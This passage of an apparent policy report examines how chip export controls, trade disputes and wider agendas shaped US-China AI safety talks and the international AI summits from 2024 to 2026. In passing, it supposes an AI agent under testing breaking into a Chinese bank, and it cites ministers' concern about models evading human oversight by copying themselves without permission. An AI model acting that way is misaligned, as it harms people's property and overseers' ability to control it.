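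Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but the Hopper family includes chips other than the H200, so the company's accounts don't show how many H200s it sold. Nvidia then stopped shipping the licensed chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports, and gave no reason.

Bessent blamed weak sales on a "paucity of orders" from a country building its own chip industry. Orders were low, but his remark misleadingly suggests that demand was too. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's products, and Beijing was rationing the H200. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that the American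 rules allowed.

Beijing had several reasons to refuse the chips. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, at least for running models, and in July it reportedly told some of them that they could import limited numbers of H200s for training. It also feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25 per cent.

The main reason, dependence, closely fits Carnegie's theory. Chinese companies would have profited from American chips, but relying on them would have given Washington leverage over China. Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. After hearing this from the US government, Chinese buyers could not treat their supply as secure.

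### Whether one trade invites another

Earlier administrations told China that security controls were not open to negotiation. Just Security expects Chinese negotiators to press for more concessions now that Washington has abandoned that position. China appeared to benefit from the change early on. Before talks in Stockholm in the summer of 2025, the administration reportedly froze new export controls to avoid upsetting China. That September, a specialist in ChinaFile's discussion *Chips and Soybeans* said Beijing was using the prospect of a summit to win concessions on both chips and Taiwan. Three months later, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

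But a government can trade away some chip controls and still refuse to give up others, as Washington did. It never approved Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the H200 as still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026. Washington also tightened its controls that month, just before a summit.

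Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on chip-making machines, which are meant to hold back China's industry, from "transactional" ones, which are meant for bargaining. Just Security recommends that Washington say publicly which controls it will not trade away. This would help only if others believed it, and the changing explanations of the H20 ban make it harder to believe. Officials could improve their credibility by keeping such a control in force when a trade partner offers something attractive for it.

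Washington's argument for selling chips to China also gives China a way to obtain further concessions without asking for them. The administration said that Nvidia should be free to compete wherever Huawei could offer a similar chip. Rhodium Group points out that this gives China an extra reason to support its own chip makers, since each improvement in their products strengthens the case for selling it better American chips.

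Allies have also drawn lessons from these trades. The United States persuaded the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to accept commercial losses by arguing that advanced chips in China were a danger to everyone. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warns that such requests will be less convincing now that Washington licenses chips for a share of the revenue. Countries may also hesitate to buy American AI systems if they expect Washington to restrict them during a future trade dispute.

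The trades also used up a concession that American negotiators might have needed to secure AI safety commitments. Washington has licensed the H20 and the H200 without asking for any promise about testing models. It could withdraw the licences and offer them again in return for safety commitments, but China has shown that it can do without most of the chips.

### Pressure on European rules

The Trump administration has also tried to use trade to change how European countries tax and regulate American technology companies. On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. Export controls designed to hold back a rival would then be used to press allies over tax.

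Four days earlier, the European Union and the United States had issued the joint statement that included Europe's promise on chip security. In it, they also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU ruled out charging companies for heavy use of its networks, but the statement did not mention the AI Act or the EU's main laws on online platforms. In November Lutnick said in Brussels that Europe would have to change its digital rules to get lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

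A few days before his visit, the European Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU adopted a delay in 2026. Europe had strong reasons of its own for a delay. In July 2025, executives of large European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, had also called for a pause, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. American pressure may have made the delay more attractive, but the order of events doesn't show that it was the cause.

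The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for severe risks, began to apply in August 2025 as planned, even if the US government wanted to stop them.

Pressure has had a more visible effect on digital services taxes, which governments charge on the revenue of large online companies. In August 2026 the Trump administration told Britain that its threat of a 100 per cent tariff was "not a bluff". Britain then signalled that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The dispute was still unresolved in late October.

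### The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal

Washington had already suspended a technology agreement with Britain over other trade issues. The agreement, the Tech Prosperity Deal, was a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy that the two governments signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The AI part covered joint research, exports and common standards, and promised closer work between the two governments' AI testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

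In December the United States suspended the deal, which included work on AI testing, because of a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Kratsios said that work would resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" in a separate trade negotiation. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods.

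The US and UK governments cautiously resumed work on their technology deal in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy, according to a Financial Times report relayed in CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Russian news agency РИА Новости, adds that the AI and quantum parts were not progressing and that people close to the talks considered the arrangement fragile.

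Kirkwood (2026) writes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still only partial in late October. By then Andy Burnham had replaced the prime minister whose government signed the deal, but the talks remained stuck on American demands over the digital services tax and online safety rules. The reported sticking points were no longer only food and industrial goods.

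Meanwhile, Britain's business secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a similar technology partnership with the EU in June, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026). Britain may have wanted to depend less on Washington, although it had other reasons to want closer relations with Europe.

It is unclear how much safety work the suspension stopped. The British and American governments had agreed in April 2024, outside any trade deal, to develop tests for advanced AI models together, and their experts didn't need a new memorandum to talk to one another. But by including their cooperation in a larger commercial deal, the governments gave trade negotiators an opportunity to suspend it.

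### China's suspension of arms-control talks

China has also punished the United States on one issue for its conduct on another. In November 2023 the two governments held talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, their first in almost five years. In July 2024 China suspended plans for a second round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The US State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control because of other disputes.

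Beijing probably lost little by suspending the talks, which the United States wanted more. China was expanding a nuclear arsenal much smaller than the American one and did not want to discuss limits on it. This made the talks convenient to withhold, and it also makes China's motives hard to judge, because Taiwan may have been partly an excuse to leave.

After Beijing suspended the talks, the two governments could still agree on narrower matters of nuclear risk. Four months later, Biden and Xi issued their joint statement on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing could suspend AI safety talks in the same way if Washington wanted them more than Beijing did, even if the American side had kept them separate from other issues.

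### What cross-issue pressure achieves

Drezner grants that tactical linkage might make sense for a state with a lot of leverage in many areas where another country is vulnerable. He says that Trump has used it with allies by tying American security guarantees to economic concessions. With China, he writes, Trump has cared most about selling American goods and has been willing to give way on human rights and security in return.

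Defenders of linkage can point to concessions that followed its use. China resumed mineral exports after the London talks, when the United States had new controls it could trade away. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain resisted longer but began to reconsider its own tax when the threat became large enough. A government that refused on principle to connect these issues would have had less to bargain with.

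The results look less impressive given how the disputes began and what happened next. China had restricted mineral exports in response to American tariffs, so in London the United States mostly recovered supplies it had received before the trade war. Canada got its trade talks back, but in August Trump raised the tariff on many of its goods to 35 per cent, and in October he ended the talks again over a television advertisement. Canada had made its concession and was still exposed to new demands, as Carnegie's theory would predict.

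Pressure also works best when a government can make the concession quickly and visibly, such as by repealing a tax or releasing a shipment. Testing AI models takes years, and Sheehan's objection to half-hearted safety work applies to threats as much as to payments. A country that tests under threat also has a reason to become less dependent on whoever threatened it. Drezner's preference for separate bargains is therefore more persuasive for cooperation on AI testing than for a tax dispute. It is also more persuasive for China than for Canada, because China can answer a threat with one of its own.

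## What the US-China talks on AI produced, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials began formal talks on AI in May 2024. Over the next two and a half years the United States tightened its chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again, while the two governments fought a trade war and then suspended it. The talks are therefore a rough test of whether agreement on AI safety depended on chips or on trade.

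### Geneva, May 2024

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the talks to a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The United States had broadened its export controls on chips a month earlier.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side and brought technical experts. A senior diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments announced no agreement and no date for a second round.

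McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, later said the Chinese "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks" (Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026). He favours tight chip controls, so he is not neutral. But China's own summary of the meeting confirms at least one part of his account, that China objected to the restrictions.

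It is less clear whether the objections showed bad faith. The controls limit what Chinese companies can build, so Beijing could reasonably see them as the first thing to discuss in any talks about AI. Either way, China tried to add an issue and the United States declined to bargain over it. China did reveal something about its priorities, as Trager's bargaining model would predict when more than one issue is under negotiation.

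On the day of the meeting, Biden announced that he would raise the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. The Chinese delegation attended despite the tariff dispute and the chip controls, though these may have made it less willing to agree to anything.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments put the nuclear commitment in their written accounts of the meeting.

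The commitment did not define control or provide for inspections. If an AI system recommends a launch and a general has two minutes to accept or reject the advice, a human still makes the decision but may have no realistic way to check the recommendation. The two presidents did not say whether this would be acceptable.

The promise also required little of either side. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, and neither Washington nor Beijing had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. Either side would have gained almost nothing by cheating, so the promise could meet the condition for a self-enforcing agreement without being linked to a tariff cut or a chip sale. Its survival therefore doesn't show whether a more demanding promise, such as delaying a profitable model, would also hold by itself.

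Neither government withdrew its nuclear commitment during the trade dispute that followed. About two weeks after the statement, the United States restricted exports of the advanced memory that AI chips need. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals with electronic and military uses.

### Beijing, May 2026

The Geneva talks never resumed, and the trade war took up most of 2025. Trump and Xi reached a truce that October, which made possible a series of summits, starting with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

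Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced during the visit that the two countries would discuss AI and set up a protocol on best practices. He said the countries could have "wholesome discussions" because "we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which guardrails, he said the ones "we talk about all the time".

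According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, and would address shortages of rare earths. The two presidents also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The fact sheet's detailed list of achievements did not include AI. This may be because it was written for workers, farmers and manufacturers, but the omission also suggests that AI was a minor part of the visit for the White House.

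China was more definite. On 19 May a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the view that Washington was pushing a reluctant Beijing into safety talks, although agreeing to talk commits a government to very little.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

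The first session took place in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Both teams were trade negotiators, and they discussed AI alongside tariffs in their eighth round of economic consultations. China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

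The officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Greer said chip controls were not on the AI agenda. If so, the Americans kept the issue that dominated Geneva out of the New York talks, even though the officials present were the ones best placed to trade concessions on chips for something else.

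Musgrave's point about government offices applies here. At Geneva, a deal exchanging tariffs for AI commitments would have needed several agencies that were not leading the talks. In New York, Bessent and He Lifeng were already responsible for both subjects, which made linking them easier, whether or not anyone intended to do so.

At the end of Xi's visit, the governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match on substance. However, the White House said the next exchange would happen "by November" and China said "in November". The texts also use different terms for the technology, because Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House said China had agreed to the new term, but China kept "AI" in its own text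 and said only that it respected the American wording.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore stay silent about almost anything without breaking the agreement.

The AI announcement was part of what China called an eight-point consensus. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists some of the other points, including an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade. The governments had also agreed to extend the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The published terms don't make any point depend on another, so either government could abandon the tariff arrangement and keep the incident channel.

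The AI dialogue depends on trade relations in one practical respect. The trade negotiators lead it, and it meets under their consultation mechanism. If Beijing suspended the trade consultations, it would have to move the AI dialogue to another forum or suspend it too. The governments may have created this dependence simply by assigning the dialogue to officials who were already meeting.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel work

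The dialogue has met at least once, in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech Bessent gave on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The planned exchange would be close to the technical exchange that Sheehan and Singer recommend.

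Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November that the next session was set for 27 November and that preparations were going through the trade mechanism. The New York session is still the only one with a public record, and neither government has published testing methods or shared standards from it.

The AI dialogue started faster than the Board of Trade, which the presidents also agreed on in May. The Board first met on 13 November, by video, almost two months after the AI dialogue. But its specialised agriculture group soon began work, discussing product rules and market access in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Neither government has announced a comparable group of technical experts for the AI dialogue.

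The incident channel is less advanced. In his November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, and nobody has reported its use. To make it work, each side would need officials who can answer at any hour, a list of events that require a call, and some way to judge whether the caller is telling the truth.

Such a channel could still be valuable. Suppose an AI agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and an early call from Washington could give them the technical details to stop the agent. Both countries would gain from that call even if they were racing each other. The case for tying the channel to a chip sale is therefore weak, because withholding the channel would be extortion in Oye's sense.

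Governments are most tempted to close crisis channels in protest during a quarrel, which is also when the channels are most useful. China suspended a military hotline during its protest over Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

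American and Chinese defence officials opened a separate working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. If it succeeds, the two governments will have a second way to send warnings, without going through the trade negotiators.

### The chip restrictions of 16 November

Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power abroad, which the earlier controls had not covered.

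Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, which also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other restricted countries, equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

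National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two features that make the rule harder to evade. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a customer can't escape it by splitting its work among several buildings. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later uses them for a restricted customer. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

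The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore running the AI dialogue with China and tightening the chip controls in the same month, and he evidently didn't see the dialogue as a reason not to tighten them.

The immediate cause was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department acted too late. Trump suggested that the department might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If he was right, Washington held back a security measure to protect the wider relationship. That would have linked chip controls to trade without any negotiation, and the link did not involve AI safety.

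The rule could also affect later bargaining, because Washington could now seek AI safety commitments in return for restoring what the rule took away. No official has proposed this.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump left for Asia on the day the Commerce Department issued the rule. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The new controls were due to take effect that day.

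On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different standards. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first but might be allowed under the second, if attacking one truck doesn't count as a major action.

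The difference matters because both countries' armed forces want to use more AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supports the understanding but warns that commanders under pressure will rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

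A promise to keep humans in control of all military decisions would be worth more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. Both sides would also be more tempted to break it, because a country that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose a battle against one that doesn't. Neither government has suggested how the other could check compliance, and software can make a machine more autonomous without any visible outward change.

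The evidence for the agreement is also limited to one official's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting included it. According to China's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't mention military decisions.

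| Meeting | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Bessent spoke of guardrails and a protocol, but the White House left AI off its list of results | An agreement to hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with another exchange by November, and an incident channel | The same, with another exchange in November |
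| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions | A call to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

The September agreement is the most solid of the three, because both governments published nearly the same terms. The Shenzhen understanding is the least solid. The two countries could have followed the example of their 2024 Lima meeting, when each wrote down the same commitment. Perhaps their officials ran out of time, or Bessent described a friendly exchange as something firmer.

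Trump's remarks were no more precise. He said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After the September summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

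China objected to the new chip rule but kept the meeting friendly. Its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to expire later that month, which gave China leverage. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing saw a good relationship with Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. Preparations for the next AI session continued.

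This is the best evidence in this sequence that AI safety talks can survive a dispute over chips. However, it covers only a few days, and Beijing had reason to wait before canceling other talks, since it could hope to get the rule softened at the next summit.

### What made the understandings possible

| Date | Chip controls | Trade relations | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Tightened seven months earlier | New American tariffs the same day | None |
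| November 2024 | In force, and tightened two weeks later | No truce | Nuclear statement |
| 2025 | Tightened and loosened | Trade war, then a truce in the autumn | None announced |
| May to September 2026 | Loosened in January | Truce | Dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | Tightened three days earlier | Truce | Unwritten military understanding |

The two governments reached understandings both after Washington had loosened its chip controls and after it had tightened them, so agreements of this kind did not require a chip concession. China also probably did not agree to the dialogue in return for H200 chips, because Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying them. But none of these agreements required China to test a model, delay a release or admit an inspector, so they can't show what China would want in return for doing so.

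The trade truce was not strictly necessary either, as the nuclear statement came without one, but it probably did more for the results of 2026. Without it, Trump and Xi would have been less likely to meet three times in a year, and the trade negotiators would have had less reason to add AI to a crowded agenda. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that Beijing wanted to prolong the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Agreeing to discuss AI was a way to keep Washington friendly without conceding much. If that was Beijing's plan, the November rule showed that it had limits.

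Leaders who meet so often also need something to announce. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both sides may want to show results and build trust by starting with something relatively easy, in this case farm trade, before harder subjects like AI and chips. But some AI issues are also easy, and the two governments have so far chosen those.

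Another possible explanation is alarm over new AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models would match it in six to twelve months. Before the Beijing summit, a White House official said the administration wanted to "open up a conversation" about AI. By September, prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation.

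The timing fits this explanation, since Trump and Xi announced no AI dialogue when they reached their truce in October 2025 but agreed to one a month after Mythos appeared. Alarm would also explain why officials chose early warnings and an incident channel, which are of little use to a government that doesn't expect incidents. It doesn't explain why they didn't go further. Governments frightened by models that can break into most computers might have agreed to share the flaws those models find, or to delay the next model until companies had fixed their software.

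Fear can also divide governments. In November Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", blamed them for AI-based attacks, and concluded that American companies had to stay at the frontier because their models were the best defence. The same worry had led him to seek talks in May.

Bessent says China talks because the United States is ahead, but this is hard to test. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks produced nothing. McGuire could answer that the lead was too small to frighten Beijing, and that the November restrictions are a step towards the pressure he recommends. Three days is too short to judge that, because a shortage of computing power takes years to have its full effect.

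The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Alarm put AI on the agenda in 2026, and the truce provided the summits and negotiators. Both sides could then agree because the terms required them to give up almost nothing. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because there were so few meetings and the truce and the new models came within months of each other.

The truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the AI dialogue continues, the truce will look less important than it does now. If China suspends the dialogue in response to the November controls, it will show that the separation Greer described was an American preference that Beijing tolerated only while it hoped for better terms.

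## How wider agendas change multilateral talks on AI safety

Two governments can limit their talks to issues that suit them both, but an agenda for ninety must include something for the many governments that have no advanced AI developer to restrain. These governments have little reason to join a summit about safety rules alone, because if the United States and China made their companies test dangerous models, people elsewhere would be safer whether or not their own governments had signed anything. Adding training, affordable computing power and investment to the agenda gives them a stronger reason to take part.

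Adding subjects such as jobs or energy leaves less time and text for safety, because officials have to agree on a statement of only a few pages. Each new subject also gives some government a reason to object. Suppose each government has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular sentence unacceptable, independently of the others. The chance that all n governments accept it is 0.98ⁿ, which is 56 per cent for the 29 governments at the first AI summit and 16 per cent for the 92 at the latest. In practice, governments object in blocs, and drafters usually soften a sentence before they lose a signatory over it, so a larger forum is more likely to produce a vague statement than none.

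### Four summits, four declarations

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India held the next three. None of the summit declarations is legally binding.

| Summit | Main subjects | Most concrete safety commitment | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Risks from the most capable models, with some text on development | Support an international research network on those risks | 28 countries and the EU | No known refusal |
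| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China is on neither list |
| Paris, 2025 | Access, jobs, energy, market concentration and governance | Keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and Britain |
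| New Delhi, 2026 | Seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency | None beyond voluntary security measures | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farm development fund | No refusal by a leading AI power |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, includes a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity, so the summit was less narrow than its reputation suggests. But its agenda for further work covered only the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Governments agreed to study those risks together and to base their own policies on them, but did not promise to test or delay any model. A statement to the UK Parliament lists more practical results that came alongside the declaration, including a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

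At the Seoul summit, leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety, yet the safety terms became more specific. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a statement in which ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

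The Paris statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains no thresholds. Its signatories praise the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The New Delhi declaration, as published on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". It has one short section on secure and trusted AI, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

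More developing countries also joined. Three African countries took part at Bletchley, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. This increase would fit the view that development attracts governments, but invitations explain part of it. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain limited its summit to 100 people representing 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. A country's absence from Bletchley therefore does not necessarily mean that it rejected the safety agenda.

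The wider agenda in Paris added new signatories, but six of the 29 Bletchley participants are missing from the list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that several Bletchley countries besides the United States and Britain refused to sign, but doesn't name them.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

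Britain explained its decision publicly in a letter from the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed it because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions about national security. At the summit, Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it evidently had no general objection to discussing wider subjects.

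Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the British government disagreed with. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also notes that President Trump had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, which was trying to stay on good terms with him. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington.

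The US government gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette pointed out. CSIS cites reports that the US disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the US had asked for the statement not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published text leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two.

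Vice President JD Vance showed little more interest in safety than in the added passages on diversity and energy. He told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025)). Removing those passages might have resolved some American objections, but a strong safety agreement would probably have drawn new ones.

A year after declining to sign the Paris statement, the United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which covers at least as many subjects but doesn't mention the UN, diversity or climate change. This suggests that particular subjects, more than the length of the agenda, kept the Americans from signing in Paris. The New Delhi text also leaves out hard questions about national security, so either Britain had lowered its standards or its explanation for not signing in Paris was incomplete.

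### The United Nations route

Unlike a summit host, the UN can't choose which countries take part, and most of its 193 members are developing countries. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the resolution on both AI's potential to speed up development and the dangers of systems that people design or use badly. He finds that many other international documents also pair opportunities with risks. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity, with American support.

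That September, UN members brought the two subjects together in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. They agreed to create an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. In the same part of the compact, they asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set out the details of its scientific panel on AI and its dialogue on AI governance. The panel has 40 experts, who assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. They can inform governments but can't set rules for them. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. It scheduled the first two meetings of the dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in AI capacity, human rights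 and open-source software.

Putting capacity building and governance in one text probably helped win votes, but the members didn't make either depend on the other. A country can receive training without testing its models, and testing them doesn't entitle it to computing power. The Montreal Protocol's fund, by contrast, paid for the changes members had promised to make.

### What developing countries ask for, and what China offers

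India's chosen theme for the New Delhi declaration was that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The governments that endorsed it called for greater "affordability of and access to AI resources". At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments had proposed a $60 billion African AI fund and recognised AI's "transformative potential" in a declaration that Natorski quotes. For these governments, being left without AI is at least as pressing a danger as someone else's model escaping control.

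In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, to widen access to AI. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. Such an organisation would also help Chinese companies find customers. It is not clear what its members would have to do about dangerous models.

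In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander still described the organisation as a proposal. They would keep the US-China talks on AI risk separate from both the organisation and an American-led coalition to shape AI rules, an idea suggested at a meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies. If the organisation and the coalition both went ahead, two blocs could compete for developing countries' support. That might bring these countries better terms on access, but a bloc that wants members quickly has a reason to ask little of them on safety.

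So far, developing countries have won little more on access to AI than others have on safety. In New Delhi, the governments only took note of a charter on spreading AI resources, which they described as "voluntary and non-binding". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people had hoped the summit would help countries outside the two AI giants shape the technology, and that some left with mixed feelings.

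In the earlier example of chips and testing, each state accepted a loss on one issue to make a larger gain on the other. In New Delhi, no government offered to trade access for safety, and nobody accepted a meaningful loss on any issue. The declaration is therefore poor evidence that such trades fail.

### Whether the wider agenda weakened safety

Broader agendas have not always come with weaker safety commitments. In Paris and New Delhi the agenda grew and the safety commitments shrank, but Seoul's agenda was formally broader than Bletchley's and its safety terms were the most detailed of the four. About as many governments joined the Seoul ministers' statement as had joined Bletchley's declaration. The terms may have been easier to agree on because China did not sign them, but they still show that ministers can address development and severe risks in the same document.

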